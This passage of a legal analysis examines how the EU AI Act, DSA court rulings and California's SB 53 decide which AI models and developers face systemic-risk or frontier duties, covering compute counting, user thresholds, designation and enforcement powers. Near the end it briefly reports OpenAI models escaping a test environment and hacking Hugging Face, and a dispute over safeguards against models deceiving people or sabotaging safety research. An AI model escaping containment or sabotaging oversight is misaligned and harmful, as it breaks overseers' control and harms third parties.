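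None of these examples deals directly with a corporate group in which one subsidiary trains the model, a second owns the brand and a third signs the contracts with European customers. The definition points towards the company whose name is on the model, if that company also had it developed. The Commission has handled a similar problem under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. According to the General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission notified its decision on TikTok to the group's main EU establishment in Dublin and sent a copy to ByteDance, which controls the group. Sending the parent a copy makes it harder for anyone in the group to claim ignorance, but it does not settle which company owes the duties.

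Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, it must use a fixed limit instead. For an original with systemic risk, this limit is a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the original took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of its compute would be 10²⁶ FLOP, thirty times the fixed limit. The modifier would then take on provider duties at a much lower level of compute because the original developer did not disclose its figure.

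### Counting users under the AI Act

To designate a model below the compute threshold, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Most of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act describe the model itself, including its number of parameters, training data and benchmark results, but two concern reach. The first is the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no figure. The second is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union.

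This presumption has a narrower effect than the one based on compute. It establishes one criterion, and the Commission must still decide whether to designate the model.

The threshold of 10,000 registered business users can also be hard to apply, because the Act does not define the term. A firm with 40 employee accounts could count as one user or 40, and a freelancer could count as a business or a consumer. Suppose 9,000 European companies have accounts with the developer and another 3,000 use the model through a cloud provider. The total exceeds the threshold only if registration with the cloud provider counts.

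The criterion works poorly for models that anyone can download. Thousands of companies may run such a model without registering, so its count of registered users could be close to zero even if its reach is very large. Download figures would not reliably show how many companies use it, because one company may download a model many times and another may download it once for all its offices.

### Zalando v Commission

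The fullest ruling on a disputed reach figure came in a case about an online fashion shop under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). A platform with at least 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated a "very large online platform". It must then assess its service's systemic risks every year and undergo independent audits.

Zalando, a retailer based in Berlin, sells its own goods and lets other companies sell on the same site through its Partner Programme. Only the Partner Programme is an online platform under the DSA, because it is the only part of the site where Zalando stores and publishes information from other sellers. In early 2023 Zalando reported that about 83.3 million people a month used the whole site, and it attributed 30.8 million of them to the Partner Programme. The law firm Pinsent Masons (2025) explains that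 Zalando reached the lower figure by multiplying the total by 37%, the programme's share of sales. The Commission used the 83.3 million figure and designated the platform in April 2023.

The General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, upheld Zalando's designation on 3 September 2025 in Case T-348/23. It rejected sales as a measure of active recipients because anyone exposed to the other sellers' information counts, including a shopper who looks at their dresses and then buys shoes from Zalando.

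Zalando couldn't say how many people had been exposed. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, shoppers saw a single page and learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or similar option. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million people as exposed, according to *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

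The figure of 83 million was probably too high, but Zalando was probably still above the threshold of 45 million. For the true figure to be below that, more than 38 million of the site's visitors, or 46%, would have to have seen nothing from any outside seller. That is hard to believe, because outside sellers account for 37% of sales and share product pages with Zalando.

A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the judges accepted that Zalando could have counted only the exposed visitors if it had found a reliable way to do so. They left the choice of method to the provider, which is responsible for choosing one that does not undercount. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* adds that the court tolerated overcounting because designation depends on passing a threshold, not on the exact number. This reasoning works for platforms far from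 the threshold, but a 15% overcount would subject a platform with 40 million actual recipients to duties that the legislature did not intend for it.

Zalando also objected that the number of users is a poor measure of danger, much as critics of compute thresholds say compute is. It says it received 414 notices about its partners' products in about five weeks of 2023, and that only two led it to remove anything. The court still accepted the user count because a marketplace of that size could expose a large part of the population to dangerous goods.

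Amazon also challenged its designation, but it could hardly dispute the count because it had published a statement in February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million active recipients (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The General Court upheld the designation in November 2025.

Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) reports that the company argues, among other things, that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The appeal, Case C-724/25 P, was still pending in March 2026. Because it is limited to points of law, the Court of Justice is unlikely to recount the shoppers, but it could decide that the Commission had no right to presume that all of them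 were exposed.

### Would the same rule work for AI models?

If the ruling stands, a company that cannot separate the users who count towards a threshold from those who don't may have all of them counted. This rule is easiest to apply to business users. Suppose a developer has 14,000 registered accounts in the EU and believes that about 8,000 belong to businesses, but never asked the account holders. By analogy with Zalando, the Commission could count all 14,000 and apply the presumption of high impact. That seems fair, because the developer designed the sign-up form and could have asked.

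The legal basis would be weaker under the AI Act than under the DSA. The DSA requires platforms to publish their user numbers every six months, and the General Court relied on the provider's responsibility for that count. The AI Act has no equivalent duty for models, so the Commission would first have to ask for the numbers. A developer that had never received such a request could reasonably say it had no reason to sort its accounts.

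Other cases depend on who holds the records. A cloud company that resells a model usually knows which customers are businesses, while the developer may see only a monthly total. Counting every reseller account against the developer would penalise it for a lack of information that it did not cause and may be unable to fix. The Commission should first ask the cloud company which customers are businesses.

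When one chatbot uses several models, its developer is often in a better position than Zalando was. Users may not know which model answered them, but the developer can check its logs. A developer that can count each model's users separately would have no reason to accept the chatbot's total user count for each model.

A similar dispute may arise over ChatGPT under the DSA. The news site PYMNTS reports that a Commission spokesman said language models could fall under that law, case by case, and that OpenAI had published a user figure for ChatGPT's search feature. If OpenAI can tell who used search, the Zalando judgment supports counting only those people as the feature's users. If it can't, the Commission could try to count everyone who used the chatbot.

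The rule would be hardest to defend for training compute. If a developer had lost the records that separate training from other work, counting every hour on its cloud bill as training could put a small model over the threshold. Most of Zalando's visitors had plausibly seen an outside seller's product, but it would be false to assume that a cluster spent most of its time on training if it mainly serves users. The Commission would then need other evidence, such as the model's size.

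### The Meta and TikTok fee rulings

A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court ruled against the Commission in two cases about counting users. Very large platforms pay an annual fee for their supervision, in proportion to their active recipients. To set the fees for 2023, the Commission applied one method to every platform, using data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, instead of the platforms' own figures, which they had calculated in different ways. It attached the method to each company's fee decision.

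TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the reported numbers and asked for more information where they seemed incomplete. The General Court disagreed, because the rules list a platform's reported figures, information obtained on request and "any other information available" as alternatives, with no order of priority. The Commission also had good reason to prefer a common method, because a fair division of the fees depends on how the platforms compare.

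TikTok won on a different point, the legal form the Commission used to set its method of counting users. The DSA requires the Commission to set out the detailed method for calculating fees in a delegated act, a general measure that supplements a law. Before adopting one, the Commission must consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament and the Council can object before it takes effect. The judges held that the way of counting users was an essential part of the fee method, so the Commission could not bypass this scrutiny by putting the counting method in individual decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), another press release, reports the same outcome in Meta's case, T-55/24, as in TikTok's, T-58/24.

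Neither company got its money back immediately. The court found no error in the obligation to pay and kept the decisions in effect while the Commission corrects the method, for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. The Commission has appealed, which postpones the date they become final.

### Could a developer attack the AI guidelines in the same way?

The Commission's rules for counting training compute are in an annex to its guidelines. Like the user-counting method, these rules are general and detailed, and the Commission says it will base enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer could argue that the rules also belong in a delegated act. Article 53(5) of the AI Act would allow this, because it lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how to measure and calculate items in a developer's technical documentation, which include training compute.

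The Commission can reasonably reply that TikTok was challenging a decision that set its fee, whereas the guidelines do not bind developers, and that the AI Act tells the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the law. The DSA also required a delegated act for the fee method, while Article 53(5) of the AI Act only permits one. In Zalando, the same court had held that the Commission's decision not to use an optional power to define the counting method did not by itself make the designation rules too uncertain.

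Garot thinks the fee rulings have in effect made that option compulsory for user counts. Even if the Court of Justice agrees, the argument would be hard to extend to AI. The General Court reasoned that the DSA uses a single concept of active recipients for both designation and fees, so it should be defined and measured the same way for both. But training compute does not determine any fee under the AI Act.

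The reply is a better defence of the guidelines than of a decision that relies on them. In the earlier example, the developer's model reaches 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP only if private synthetic data counts. If the Commission classified that model as posing systemic risk, it would have to show that the Act requires the data to be counted, because citing its own annex would not be enough. Recital 111 gives it a solid argument for this.

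The Commission would find it much harder to defend its rule that a modifier becomes a provider after using a third as much compute as was used to train the original model. It acknowledges that the Act does not specify when a modifier becomes a provider, and it chose the one-third threshold itself. A decision that depended on that threshold would be the easiest to challenge.

A delegated act would remove much of this risk, though it would be somewhat slower. At the TikTok hearing, the Commission objected that it might have to update a detailed method every year. The judges were unconvinced, but the concern is more serious for AI, where training techniques change quickly. In February, Brandstätter and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had given the DSA method for counting users a lower priority (*EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, 2026).

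## Who decides under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, the developer is the first to determine whether its own model belongs to the class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which Article 51 defines. The European Commission can accept that finding or replace it with its own, which then stands unless the Commission changes it or an EU court annuls it. *Article 52*, a page in the Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out the classification procedure.

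### Two routes into the class

A model enters the class without any official decision as soon as it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Otherwise, it enters only if the Commission finds, using the criteria in Annex XIII, that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Most models on the automatic route will qualify through the presumption for training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Commission's guidelines, compute is also the only trigger for notification, in which the developer reports that its model meets or will meet the threshold. The Commission could change this by adding benchmarks and other indicators through a delegated act.

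For now, on the Commission's reading, a developer could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distil a model that performs as well as the best on the market without having to notify anyone. Yet under Article 51 the model belongs to the class from the day it has those capabilities, and the guidelines confirm that the developer's duties begin then. Unless the developer volunteers the information, the heavier duties will have little effect until the Commission finds the model and makes a decision about it.

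### The developer's estimate

Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate its total compute before the large pre-training run starts. Recital 112 of the Act assumes that companies can tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute for as long as the model is in use.

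Training compute continues to add up after release, because the Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as further development of the same model. A developer might release a model trained with 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then use 6 × 10²³ on each of three updates. The third update would bring the total to 1.03 × 10²⁵, above the 10²⁵ threshold, and the developer would have to notify the Commission about a model that had been on sale for months.

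The two-week notification period begins when the model meets the requirement or when "it becomes known" that it will, so a dispute about a late notification can depend on what the company's staff knew. In the earlier example, the developer used 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and crossed the threshold only because of fine-tuning and synthetic data. If its engineers approved the plan for that extra work on 1 March and finished training on 30 June, the deadline was probably 15 March, not 14 July. The guidelines may make the deadline even earlier, because they call for notification once the developer can reasonably foresee that it is reasonably likely to meet the threshold, which can happen before it knows that it will.

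Developers file notifications through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents. A notification must include the compute estimate and explain how the developer reached it, including any approximations. The guidelines call for two significant figures, which is too coarse for a model near the threshold. Totals of 1.03 × 10²⁵ and 9.96 × 10²⁴ both round to 1.0 × 10²⁵, although the second is below the threshold. A developer this close would do better to send the unrounded figure, because under the Act the notification must demonstrate that the model meets the requirement.

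### Arguing that a model does not belong

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The usual argument would be that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the developer must provide the evidence. The Commission wants actual or forecast benchmark results. It also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will be able to use.

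When notification is due before training, the model does not exist yet, so the developer has to argue from forecasts, such as those based on the results of smaller models. The guidelines compare the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, which disadvantages a developer with a long training run. For example, a developer might forecast in January that its model will equal the best on the market. Its rivals may have moved ahead by the time it releases the model in July, but the January comparison would still put the model in the class with stricter duties.

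The Commission will not let a developer escape the class by pointing to its safeguards, such as a plan to train the model to refuse requests for help with hacking. In the Commission's view, the model still poses the risk, and the safeguards are part of how the developer meets the resulting duties.

Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission sends the developer a draft decision to respond to and gives it access to the Commission's file. The final decision must include reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, although it gives the developer only two weeks to notify the Commission. A delay mainly hurts the developer, because its duties apply while it waits.

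An acceptance releases the developer from the extra duties from the day it learns of the decision. But the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if its information turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change the acceptance to a rejection.

### When the Commission acts on its own

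If the developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model, placing it in the class by formal decision. Under the guidelines, it can do this either because the developer failed to notify it of a model that met the automatic test or because the model qualifies under Annex XIII. The table compares both kinds of designation with a rejection of the developer's arguments.

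| Decision | What the Commission concludes | When the model joins the class | Right to request reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of arguments, Article 52(3) | The developer failed to show that the model poses no systemic risk | When it met the automatic test | None in Article 52 |
| Designation for failure to notify, Article 52(1) | The model met the automatic test and the developer did not notify | When it met the automatic test | None in Article 52 |
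| Designation under Annex XIII, Article 52(4) | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models | When the Commission informs the developer | After six months, for new reasons |

None of these procedures is designed for a dispute about the compute count. Article 52 lets a developer contest classification only in a notification, and a developer that believes its model is below the threshold has no reason to send one. If the Commission thinks the developer in the earlier example used 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it can designate the model because the developer failed to notify it, and that failure also exposes the developer to a fine. The Commission would then have to defend its arithmetic and its view that private synthetic data counts toward the total.

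Alternatively, the Commission could designate the same model under Annex XIII without proving that the total passed 10²⁵. It would instead need evidence of the model's capabilities or reach, and the developer of a model designated this way would not have broken the duty to notify. The Commission would probably rely on the total if it had good records and on the Annex XIII criteria if it had good test results.

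A developer whose model is designated under Annex XIII must wait six months before requesting reassessment, and another six months after each refusal. Its reasons must be objective, detailed and new since the decision. Evidence that newer models have overtaken its own should qualify. An old log that the developer overlooked probably would not, because its contents predate the decision. In that case, the developer would have to raise the mistake in court.

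Developers that notify have no equivalent right, even though their models also become outdated. The Commission expects the level of high-impact capabilities to rise over time, but a model's compute total never falls. A developer that notified a model in 2025 could reasonably ask in 2028 whether it was still among the most advanced. Article 52 doesn't prevent the Commission from considering such a request, but doesn't require it to either, so a developer that followed the rules could end up with fewer rights than one the Commission designated under Annex XIII.

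### Alerts from the scientific panel

A scientific panel of independent AI experts can prompt the European Commission to act by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning about a particular model. The Commission has recruited 60 experts to the panel, which also advises it on classification, among other things. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a page on a site that republishes EU law, says that at least a simple majority of the members must support an alert. That is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

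Under *Article 90*, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. It does not put the model in the class, and the Commission can disagree with it.

The only alerts that Article 52(4) mentions as a starting point for designation are those about a concrete risk. It omits alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, but this matters little for designation itself because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative. Those alerts are more useful earlier, when the Commission needs legal authority to investigate.

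### Requests for documents and tests of the model

The Commission has two main powers to check a developer's account. One, under Article 91, is to request the documentation the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. That documentation covers computing resources, so one request could produce the compute figure and some of the data needed to check it.

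When the Commission requests information from a developer, it must state the purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

*Article 92* also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts. It can do so to assess compliance when the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

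Both powers are directed at the model's provider. This limits their use in a dispute about compute, where the best independent evidence may be a cloud company's billing records. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask the developer for its copies of the bills, but it cannot demand the records from a company that only rented out the chips. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions searches. Mondaq reports that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates the AI systems it supervises, such as an application built by the same company as the underlying model. For a model's training records, it has to rely on written requests.

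### Can the Commission investigate a developer that denies its model is in the class?

A developer could object that powers to check compliance with the stricter duties can't be used until someone has shown that those duties apply to it. The strength of this objection depends on what the developer denies.

This objection is weak if the developer accepts that it provides a general-purpose model and denies only that it passed 10²⁵ FLOP. That developer usually has to document its compute whether or not the model poses systemic risk. The duty to notify is also part of the Act, so the Commission can request records to check whether the developer breached that duty. The same applies to a free open-source model that is exempt from the documentation duty, because Article 91 extends to additional information. A recital reproduced in Springlex (2024) supports this reading because it allows the AI Office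 to investigate "possible infringements", not only proven ones.

Testing the model is harder to justify on this basis. The Commission could say it is assessing compliance with the duty to notify, but its guidelines tie that duty to compute, and a benchmark score cannot show how many operations went into training. Access to the model's internal files would reveal the number of parameters but not the amount of training data, and the short formula for compute requires both.

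The objection is stronger for a model that everyone agrees is below the threshold. The Commission might want to test whether a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP matches the most advanced ones, but there may be no breach to investigate. Its power to investigate systemic risks covers only models "with systemic risk", which is what the Commission would be trying to establish.

A qualified alert offers the best way round this problem. When the panel suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". This probably means that the Commission can use each power after an alert even if that power's own conditions are not met, though no court has ruled on it. A developer could argue that those conditions still apply, but then the Commission might be unable to test the panel's suspicion in the cases where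 it was hardest to resolve from documents, and the alert would achieve little. Until a court rules, the Commission would be wise to get an alert before demanding access to a model below the threshold, even if it could start the designation without one. It can also test any publicly available model without using these powers.

Some developers may deny that they are providers. The definition of a provider requires placing a model on the market, yet the guidelines call for notification before training begins. A company training its first model has not yet placed one on the market, so it could argue that it has no duty to notify and that the Commission cannot send it a request under Article 91. Recital 112 supports the Commission, because it assumes that providers can know about the threshold before training is complete. But a company with an earlier model already on the EU market would find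 it hard to claim that it was entirely outside the Commission's reach.

### How much access evaluators can demand

The Act leaves the details of evaluations to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026. Under this regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, conditions and deadline. The decision can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model must respond, so that a developer cannot obstruct the tests with a slow connection.

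The Commission can ask for much more than the API that customers use, including source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Evaluators can receive every level of access that the developer's employees have. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so a simple benchmark test would not justify a demand for the weights.

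Employee-level access matters in disputes about a model's capabilities because the public version may refuse dangerous requests that an internal version would carry out. An evaluator who tested only the public version could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The listed forms of access are less useful for counting compute because they concern the model and the computers that host it. The training logs may be on a different cluster, and the Commission would have to request those under Article 91.

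The Commission can also tell the developer to turn off any logging that would record the evaluation. This keeps the tests confidential and makes it harder to prepare a model for the same questions next time. But it also leaves the developer without its own record of what the evaluators did, so it will depend on the Commission's notes if it wants to dispute a score.

### Who counts as an independent expert

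When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider their contracts with the developer concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any evaluations they have done for the Commission. Each expert must declare their interests and protect confidential information.

The Commission weighs these factors, and none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. A laboratory that tested a model for one company eight months ago could still evaluate a competitor's model for the Commission. This flexibility is reasonable because a strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, but it gives developers room to dispute an expert's independence. A developer can submit its concerns about an expert. If nothing has changed since the appointment,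 the Commission can dismiss the expert over such an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves a lack of independence.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It could therefore ask an expert who voted for an alert about a model to evaluate that model, and none of the listed factors covers this. Even an expert with no ties to any company might be reluctant to find that the alert was a mistake. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing panel members who voted against the alert or took no part in the vote.

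### Replying to the Commission's findings

The implementing regulation also governs proceedings that can end in a fine. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can ask for more time. The reply can be up to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, which is well over 30,000 words. Annexes that serve only as evidence do not count towards the limit, so the developer can attach logs and test results. Three weeks is probably enough to explain an existing compute count, but it would be tight for a developer that had to repeat a large set of capability tests.

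After receiving the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A limited number of lawyers, economists and technical experts who are not employees of the developer can normally see the file without redactions, except for some documents such as the internal papers of the Commission and the scientific panel. These advisers must not pass on what they read.

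This arrangement should work well in disputes about compute, because most of the evidence will be the developer's own records. Disputes about capability are harder, because the Commission may compare a model with rivals' unpublished results to decide whether it is among the most advanced. The developer's advisers could see those results but could not discuss them with its engineers, who are best placed to notice that two companies had run the same test differently. Within a week of getting access, the advisers can ask for a version of a document that the developer may read, but the Commission will agree only in exceptional cases.

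These rules on replies and files, including the 21-day minimum and the right to have outside advisers read the unredacted file, apply to the fining procedure, not to decisions under Article 52. A developer that contests its classification still has the right to be heard and to see its file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Mishcon de Reya quotes a recital that adds, where needed, the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation.

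As a result, the same fact can be decided under two sets of rules. If the Commission designates a model because the developer failed to notify, it decides under the general rules for Article 52 that the model met the automatic test. If it then seeks to fine the developer for the same failure, the developer can contest the compute count again, with the fuller safeguards. The Commission could reduce the risk of conflicting findings by offering 21 days and access through outside advisers in both procedures, which the regulation does not prevent.

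The developer may also need its records for years. The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. If the breach was continuous, that period starts on the day it ends. Each request for information restarts the period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### The first information requests

The Commission could not use these powers against developers until 2 August 2026. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. Even after August, the Commission prefers to start with informal technical dialogues and use its formal powers only if those are not sufficient, according to its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

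The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but 24 August fits better with Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, which reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

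Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions about security and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's Polish news report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions, which is hard to reconcile with her figures. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, as the German news agency dpa reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

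Mätzler says the document was titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that a company does not have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 makes no such distinction for models, and under it the provider "shall supply" the information. A developer that ignored the request because of its title would risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

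The requests were mainly about conduct. Mondaq lists security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release as the subjects of the safety questions, and does not mention classification. But Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties, so the AI Office must already have had a working list of those providers. It could have drawn that list from notifications, its earlier talks with companies or its own estimates. A company that received the additional questions but believed its model was outside the class would have had good reason to say so in its reply.

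By 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's news report *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which also notes that a request for information does not establish a breach. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

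The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report. It will need staff to run them. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety.

More access will not remove every dispute about capability. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office still depends on definitions and criteria that the developers set themselves. She cites OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, which counted the model's refusals as successes on the assumption that it could have done the task. This makes a model look more capable. A developer trying to stay out of the class would have an incentive to count refusals as failures, and its lower score could be accurate under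 its own rules. The Commission should therefore ask for the scoring rules as well as the scores.

### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It sets no date for the first version. The Commission does not appear to have published a list by early December 2026. No decision to designate a model, or to accept or reject a developer's arguments, appears to be public either. The Commission may have received notifications and settled some cases privately.

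The secrecy makes it harder for other companies to work out which rules apply. Under the guidelines, the compute limit for a company that modifies another developer's model depends on whether the original poses systemic risk. The documentation exemption for free open-source models depends on the same question, so users of those models also need the answer. Without a list, they all have to ask the original developer or make their own estimate. The Commission could solve much of this by publishing the names of the models, without revealing anyone's compute figures.

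## Who decides under United States and South Korean law?

In California, each company works out for itself whether it is a frontier developer under the state's law, SB 53. No official decides this in advance, because the law has no counterpart to the EU's notification and designation procedures. A company that concludes the law doesn't apply to it need not tell anyone. New York and Illinois will require the largest developers to register from January 2027. South Korea relies on a ministry that can inspect a company's offices.

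### California: a court decides, after the event

Both of SB 53's categories apply automatically, according to AGORA's database copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it passes the 10²⁶ threshold or starts a training run meant to pass it. It is a large frontier developer if its group's revenue is also above $500 million.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, giving details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report does not have to state training compute, so readers cannot use it to check the developer's status under the law. A company that publishes no report may be below the threshold or may be breaking the law. SB 53 also does not require developers to keep compute records. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that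 a developer has redacted from its published documents.

SB 53's rule for counting training computation is much shorter than the European Commission's. The total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The statute does not mention synthetic data, and "include" could introduce either a complete list or a few examples. If a developer uses 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations on the listed steps and another 6 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data, its total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold only if the synthetic data counts. SB 53 gives no California agency the power to settle the point by regulation, so a court would have to interpret the definition without official guidance.

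The law is clearer for companies that adapt someone else's model. If a start-up uses 10²³ operations to fine-tune a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ to train, the result is probably still a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so the law appears not to cover the start-up.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. If a company denied being one, the court would have to decide how much compute the company had used and how much revenue it had earned before imposing a penalty. That would be the first official finding on either fact, and it might come years after the training run. No court appears to have made such a finding yet.

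Under SB 53, an honest mistake about coverage is not a complete defence. The law excuses a false statement about risk if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. It has no similar exception for a developer that published no safety framework because it miscounted its compute, although a court might impose a smaller penalty. A developer that wanted certainty sooner could ask a court to declare that it was not covered, but California courts generally require an actual dispute first.

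SB 53's penalties do not apply to smaller frontier developers, but the Attorney General might still use the state's unfair competition law against them, because it covers unlawful business practices and courts have long let plaintiffs use it to enforce other statutes. The court would then have to decide whether the developer met the compute threshold, but not whether it met the revenue threshold.

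### What the Attorney General can demand before suing

The Attorney General's power to collect evidence comes from California's Government Code, not from SB 53. The Code allows the heads of state departments to subpoena documents and testimony and to send written questions. If the recipient refuses, the department can ask a court to enforce the demand.

California courts do not require the department to have evidence of a violation before demanding information. The department must be investigating something within its authority, and its demand must be reasonably specific and relevant. A developer would therefore struggle to withhold its training logs by arguing that nobody had yet shown that its training run exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The Attorney General can also subpoena third parties, including a cloud company that rented out the chips. This is an advantage over the European Commission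 in a dispute about compute, because the Commission can send formal requests for information only to the model's provider.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September 2026. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. In the best known of these incidents, OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena does not mean investigators have found a violation. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over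 incidents involving its AI models*.

About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. None of these allegations depends on training compute or revenue. OpenAI would be unlikely to win a dispute about either figure, but the suit shows that the Attorney General can pursue a developer over a dangerous incident without first proving that SB 53 covers that developer. Florida's attorney general has also sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight.

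Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 adds protections for workers who report violations to the Attorney General, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who ran the computing cluster and knows the true compute total may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

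### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a framework requires extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability, reaching it triggers a duty much as meeting a statutory threshold would, except that the company chose the threshold. The first public allegation of an SB 53 breach concerned a threshold that OpenAI had written for itself.

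OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out OpenAI's risk categories. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

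OpenAI denied any violation, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability in "proxy evaluations" (tests that stand in for a direct measurement), and OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

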